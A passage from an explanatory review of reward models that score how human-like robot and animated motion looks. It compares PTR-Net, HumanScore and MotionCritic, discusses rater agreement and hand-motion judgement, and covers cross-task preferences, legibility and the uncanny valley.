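| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to analyse posture step by step | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1.77 | none, because its scores did not vary |

Training on the ratings explains much of PTR-Net's advantage. Gemini received at most six scored examples, while PTR-Net learned from about 800. Both video models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

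PTR-Net came closer to the panel's average ratings than a typical rater did. The 25 raters had a root-mean-square error of about 1 point against the average, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the average ranking. On its test clips, PTR-Net had a root-mean-square error of 0.79 and a correlation of 0.68. A model trained on averages can do better than a typical rater because averaging cancels much of the raters' individual taste and carelessness. This also suggests that Ding and colleagues would get more reliable labels by asking several people about each pair, though the same budget would then cover fewer pairs.

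A model could reach a correlation of 0.68 across all the clips and still predict the robots' scores poorly. Half the clips show people, who scored much higher, so a model could do fairly well just by telling people from robots. In robot training, a reward has to rank one robot's attempts against each other, but Li and colleagues do not report a separate correlation for robot clips.

The paper suggests using PTR-Net as a reward in reinforcement learning but doesn't test this, and no later experiment appears to have done so. A robot's motion would first have to be converted into PTR-Net's human body format. The network also gives one score for a whole clip, which doesn't identify which moments need to change. Policies would also start to produce motions unlike any of the rated clips, which brings the usual risk of over-optimising the score.

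### Comparing robots that copy the same motion

*HumanTracker* (August 2026) tested four existing controllers on a simulated humanoid, each trying to follow the same recorded human motion. Six doctoral researchers in robotics compared five-second clips from two controllers at a time. The project advertises 12,000 labelled pairs, but the researchers judged only 6,000, and the rest are left-right mirror images of those.

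The raters first had to check whether either robot fell or lost its balance. If neither had, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of movement and naturalness of the whole body, in that order. Their labels therefore measure how well a robot copies a motion, and human-likeness is only part of that.

A model called HumanScore learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. It also learned from pairs that raters marked as "Similar", using the loss

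−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ)

and Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Ding and colleagues could have used the same formula for their "Not Sure" answers. The model would then have learned which differences do not matter to people. They would first have needed to separate pairs that looked equally human from pairs that a rater could not judge, as *HumanTracker* did with a separate "Cannot compare" answer.

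HumanScore matched the raters' choice in 90.8 per cent of held-out pairs with a clear winner (95 per cent interval: 87 to 94 per cent). Choosing the robot with the smaller joint-angle error matched their choice in 80.5 per cent of pairs, and using position or joint-velocity error matched it in about 84 per cent. Smoothness measures agreed with the raters less often, at 72 per cent for average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and 69 per cent for average acceleration. A simple smoothness penalty would therefore miss much of what these raters cared about.

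The table shows two cases where HumanScore and joint error disagree. Joint error is in radians, and HumanScore runs from 0 to 100.

| Motions | Controller | Attempts completed | Joint error | HumanScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with objects | TWIST2 | 91.3% | 0.111 | 28.3 |
| Interacting with objects | SONIC | 97.6% | 0.128 | 54.6 |
| Close to the ground | Humanoid-GPT | 32.9% | 0.216 | 24.9 |
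| Close to the ground | SONIC | 20.1% | 0.231 | 26.5 |

When copying interactions with objects, TWIST2 matched the recorded joint angles more closely than SONIC but had only about half the HumanScore. Errors in contact or balance could explain this, because a sliding foot looks wrong even if every joint is close to its target. In the ground-level motions, SONIC scored slightly higher even though it failed more often. Preference labels do not fix the zero point of the 0–100 scale, so only the ranking means much here.

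Only one person judged each pair, so it isn't clear how much HumanScore could improve on the 90.8 per cent. If all pairs were equally hard and any two raters would agree on 83 per cent of them, each rater would give the majority answer about 91 per cent of the time. Even a model that always predicted the majority answer could match no more of the labels than that. If raters agreed more often, HumanScore would still have room to improve.

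HumanScore may also do worse on a new robot controller than it did in this test. The same four controllers produced the training and test pairs, and HumanScore ranks them in the same order on three of the four kinds of motion. A model that learned to recognise each controller's style could match many labels by always choosing the usual winner. The researchers compared every pair of controllers equally often, but that doesn't rule out this shortcut. They acknowledge that they tested HumanScore on new motions but not on new controllers, and a policy in training is in effect a new controller after every update.

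The HumanScore paper uses the score only for evaluation. It warns that a robot trained on the score could exploit its mistakes, and says that such training would need regularisation and independent human ratings. The score is also hard to use for a robot with only a task reward, because it takes as input the recorded motion that the robot is supposed to copy, and a hand learning to catch a ball, for example, has no such recording.

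Both models depended on information about motion over time. PTR-Net's rank correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.36 when Li and colleagues removed the part that processes the sequence of poses. HumanScore's agreement with raters rose steadily as it received more of each clip, from one second to five, because sliding, drift and recovery from a stumble take time to appear. Removing information about floor contact worsened its predictions most for ground-level motions. Ding and colleagues' model receives only about a third of a second of motion and no contact information. These results suggest that a longer window would be worth trying, although fingers move faster than whole bodies and may need less time.

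### Fine-tuning animated motion on human judgements

The clearest case of a model trained on human judgements of motion and then used to improve motion comes from animation. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) used existing software to generate 73,040 short clips of human movement. Ten people picked the most natural, pleasing and fault-free clip from groups of four made from the same description. Each choice ranked one clip above three others, which gave 52,563 labelled pairs in total. The researchers used these pairs to train a model called MotionCritic with the Bradley-Terry loss.

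These raters agreed far more than the hand study would suggest. When all ten answered the same 312 questions, they were unanimous on 82 per cent, and any two agreed about 90 per cent of the time. Across the whole dataset, they failed to choose a winner in only 2.3 per cent of groups, whereas Ding and colleagues' raters were unsure roughly half the time.

The instructions probably explain part of the difference. The researchers told raters to reject clips with jitter, sliding feet, distorted limbs or body parts passing through one another, and showed them examples. Raters had to pass a test before they started. An expert then checked a tenth of each batch, and the raters had to redo the batch if fewer than 90 per cent of the checked answers matched the expert's. High agreement under these conditions shows that people can apply a shared standard consistently, but not that they would have chosen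 it themselves. These faults were also obvious, whereas two robot hands that both obey their joint limits can differ in much subtler ways.

To improve the animation software, the researchers alternated its normal training on recorded motion with a second kind of update. In this second kind, the software generated a clip, MotionCritic scored it, and the researchers adjusted the software's parameters to raise the score, using a KL penalty to limit the change. They report that a small number of these steps improved the quality of the motion and brought it closer to human preferences.

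The method keeps the original training objective, much as Ding and colleagues keep the task reward. But an animated figure can't drop a ball or fall over, because the software generates its poses directly without simulating forces. The result therefore supports learning a motion score from human choices, but it doesn't show how much task success a robot would lose by following that score. The method also updates the software's parameters by calculating how each one affects the score, which is usually easier than PPO's trial and error.

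*MotionRFT* (2026) extends this work by scoring animated motion separately on whether it matches its written description, whether people prefer it, and whether it resembles recorded rather than generated motion. The last two scores can differ because people may not always prefer the motion that looks most authentic.

### Hands are harder to judge

Raters can see much more in walking and jumping than in a change in finger position. Ding and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, noting that in-hand movements are so subtle that it is hard to state a preference from video.

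*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (May 2026) reported a more direct test with simulated hands. Twenty-two people tried to distinguish a trained policy's motion from a human demonstration, and ranked the human and two kinds of policy by human-likeness. Turning a pen within the hand was the hardest task to judge. The evaluators often found no reliable clue, and their results for the best policies were close to what guessing would produce.

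The researchers conclude that the motion was nearly indistinguishable from a person's. They may be right, but raters would also have to guess if the simulated hand or the camera angle hid the differences. Including motions with a known fault, such as crossed fingers, would help test this. If raters missed those faults too, their guesses would be weak evidence that the policy moves like a person.

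This limits how much labels can improve hand movements. In Ding and colleagues' trial, the tuned policies won by the widest margin on uncapping a pen, so raters can evidently see large differences in some hand movements. But once a policy has stopped making obvious mistakes, more labels from the same videos may add mostly noise. Slower playback or a closer view might help, although a fault visible only in slow motion probably doesn't matter much to someone standing beside the robot.

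### Whether preferences carry across tasks

Using one reward model for every task means assuming that the same qualities make a motion better in all of them. Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with a robot arm in *Automatic Estimation and Evaluation of Multi-Objective Human Preferences for Learning from Demonstration*. People demonstrated household tasks, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher or closing the dishwasher door. The robot then offered different versions of each movement, generated by balancing several objectives, and learned which version the person preferred. When the person demonstrated another task, the robot tried to reuse what it had learned.

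A first study, with 10 people and a limited choice of movements, checked the method's assumptions, including the choice of objectives. In the main study, 20 people explored the options for several tasks. Their preferences varied between tasks, especially in how smooth the motion should be, and between people. According to the press release, this variation makes one-size-fits-all methods less viable. The paper's abstract is more moderate and also reports shared trends, including a desire for smooth motion.

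Such trends leave some room for a shared score. People might all want smooth motion but disagree about how smooth it should be for a given task. A shared reward model could then push every policy in the right direction but push some too far. A separate weight for each task might correct that, but it could not correct a case where people wanted opposite things in two tasks.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found a similar mixture when people could name the qualities they wanted to judge. People named speed and smoothness for setting a table, folding a garment and placing bowls. Other qualities, such as the neatness of each fold or the formality of the table, applied to only one task. None of the lists for these tasks included human-likeness.

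Participants in these studies said what they wanted a robot to do, whereas Ding and colleagues asked people which motion looked more human-like. Judgements of human-likeness could hold across tasks even if preferences do not. Someone may recognise a relaxed hand in any task but still want a firmer, faster movement when the robot is catching something. The Lowell results therefore don't refute the task-agnostic design, which also did reasonably well on the four new hand tasks. But those results, and the tennis experiment in which a motion prior needed information about the ball, weaken the case for using the design's score as a general measure of what people want.

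### Human-like motion and preferred motion

Ding and colleagues expect people to feel safer near a robot that moves like a person, but they did not ask raters about safety, trust or comfort. Hertel and colleagues compared human motion with the motion people prefer from a robot, and found no overall preference for movement like the users' own demonstrations. Users wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in those demonstrations.

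But a demonstration may be a poor example of natural movement. People showing a task to a robot may move more awkwardly than they would at home, so the smoother version could also be the more human-like one. The experiment used an arm without a human-like hand and tested only short tasks. Its results are better evidence against copying demonstrations exactly than against human-likeness as raters judge it.

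The source of a motion is also a poor guide to its quality in *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026). Ten people compared robot motion derived from videos of human hands with motion that an operator produced by remote control. They preferred the motion from the videos in 70 per cent of comparisons, or 80 per cent excluding ties. Both kinds of motion came from people, but remote control is often awkward. The raters judged whether the behaviour was reasonable, stable and useful as training data, so the result does not show which motion looked more human.

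People working with a robot may care more about understanding what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes *predictable* motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which helps an observer who does not know the goal work it out. If a robot reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, the direct path is predictable, but a path that curves away from the other cup reveals the choice sooner. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) reports an experiment in which legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion.

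A human-likeness score might discourage such exaggerated movements if raters find them unnatural. It could also help people read the robot's movements, since they have a lifetime of practice at reading one another's. Ding and colleagues' score would have little effect on the path of a reach, because it leaves out the movement of the hand's base. But it could influence how the fingers open before a grasp, which can reveal what the robot is about to pick up.

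Human-like robots may also make people uneasy. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, then recoil from those that are almost but not quite human. He called this drop the *uncanny valley*, gave a realistic prosthetic hand as one example, and expected movement to make the effect stronger. Ding and colleagues present their method as a way to help robots escape the valley, but on Mori's account, making a mechanical-looking robot more human-like could also move it into the valley.

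Piwek, McKay and Pollick (2014) tested the prediction about movement with animated characters. They found an uncanny valley for still images, but better motion made the characters more acceptable, including the one people found most unsettling when still. This suggests that improving a robot's motion is less likely to unsettle people than giving it realistic skin. The Shadow Hand is visibly a machine, so more natural finger movement probably won't make it uncanny. However, the experiment showed whole animated bodies on a screen, so it didn't test how people react to a physical robot within reach.
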